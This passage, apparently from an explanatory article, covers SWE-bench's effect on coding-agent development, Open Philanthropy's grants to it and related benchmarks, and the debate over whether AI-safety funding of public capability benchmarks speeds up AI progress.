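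SWE-bench's influence on the direction of agent development is easier to establish than its influence on the pace. SWE-agent's first version handled only Python and did not let users intervene, because the benchmark did not require other languages or user input. A benchmark that rewarded agents for asking sensible questions would have given the same teams a reason to work on that skill instead.

### Who paid for SWE-bench

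The papers on SWE-bench and SWE-agent credit the US National Science Foundation and Oracle, a software company. The SWE-bench website instead thanks Open Philanthropy, the cloud computing companies AWS and Modal, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that the benchmark ranks. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, among other causes, and its support for SWE-bench started an argument about whether people worried about those risks should pay for this kind of work.

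The $1,045,620 grant went to Princeton for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan, who co-wrote both papers. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* describes the purpose as a benchmark for how well language model agents do software engineering. The grant came from a call for proposals on testing agents on "consequential real-world tasks". The same call funded a *University of California Berkeley Software Engineering Benchmark* ($739,866), a *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* ($547,452) and a *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* ($863,143). The four grants total about $3.2 million.

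Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* dates the Princeton award to May 2024. By then the original benchmark was seven months old, SWE-bench Lite and the first SWE-agent were out, and Devin had made the benchmark famous, so the grant came too late to have started the competition over scores.

The team later released measurement tools, such as the Docker harness of June 2024 and SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of issues with visual elements that came out that October. It also released resources for building better agents, including SWE-agent 1.0 and the SWE-smith training tasks, both from 2025. Open Philanthropy describes the grant only as support for a benchmark, and neither funder's record links the money to a particular release.

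### The dispute over safety money

Open Philanthropy put all four grants under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Funders of such work reason that companies and governments cannot prepare for abilities that nobody has measured, and that a shared test gives them common evidence. SWE-bench has served this purpose at least once, when OpenAI rated o3-mini a medium risk for autonomy because of its score on Verified, which OpenAI had helped create for its risk assessments.

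A risk assessment does not need a public target. METR keeps some of its tasks private, so no start-up can practice on them to win customers, yet it publishes results that anyone can use. A funder could support that kind of test without giving developers something to aim at.

Supporters of open benchmarks respond that when many teams compete on a public test, they find out what a model can do with better tools. That matters for safety, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2024, because a model that looks safe in a weak scaffold may be more capable than its developer thinks. Outsiders could also find the faulty tests in Verified because its tasks were public, which they cannot do with a private test.

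Critics objected to the grants soon after Open Philanthropy made them, pointing out that two of the four recipients were developing agents themselves. These were Narasimhan and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon, a co-founder of the company behind OpenHands. The critics feared that money meant to reduce the risks of AI would make AI more capable sooner. The SWE-bench paper supports part of their case, since it openly states a hope of influencing how people develop language models. The concern has become more pressing as AI companies use coding agents in their own research. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, according to which AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

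Max Nadeau had responded to this concern in a webinar on the call for proposals. He said that people who build a benchmark often have to put some effort into a capable agent to show what existing models can do, but he expected most of the work to go into measurement. Results with SWE-agent support his point about needing an agent, since GPT-4 Turbo resolved far more tasks with it than with simple file retrieval. His argument does not cover SWE-smith, which exists to train models, but there is no public evidence that the grant paid for it.

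The grant's size and date are a stronger defense. One million dollars is less than 1% of the $175 million Cognition reportedly raised in 2024, and SWE-bench was already a target when the money arrived. If other people would have built much the same benchmarks anyway, the grant did little to speed up AI. But by the same reasoning, the funder can claim less credit. OpenAI paid the annotators who screened Verified and had its own reasons to want a better test, so the warning about o3-mini might well have come without Open Philanthropy.

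The conflict is sharpest for the other Princeton grant, which supports a benchmark of AI research and development led by Arvind Narayanan. People who worry about AI speeding up its own development have a strong reason to want this ability measured early, but a public leaderboard would also give companies a target in the area that worries them most. Keeping the tasks private and publishing only the results, as METR does with part of its collection, would still provide much of the early warning and make the test harder to train for. It would also allow less outside checking.
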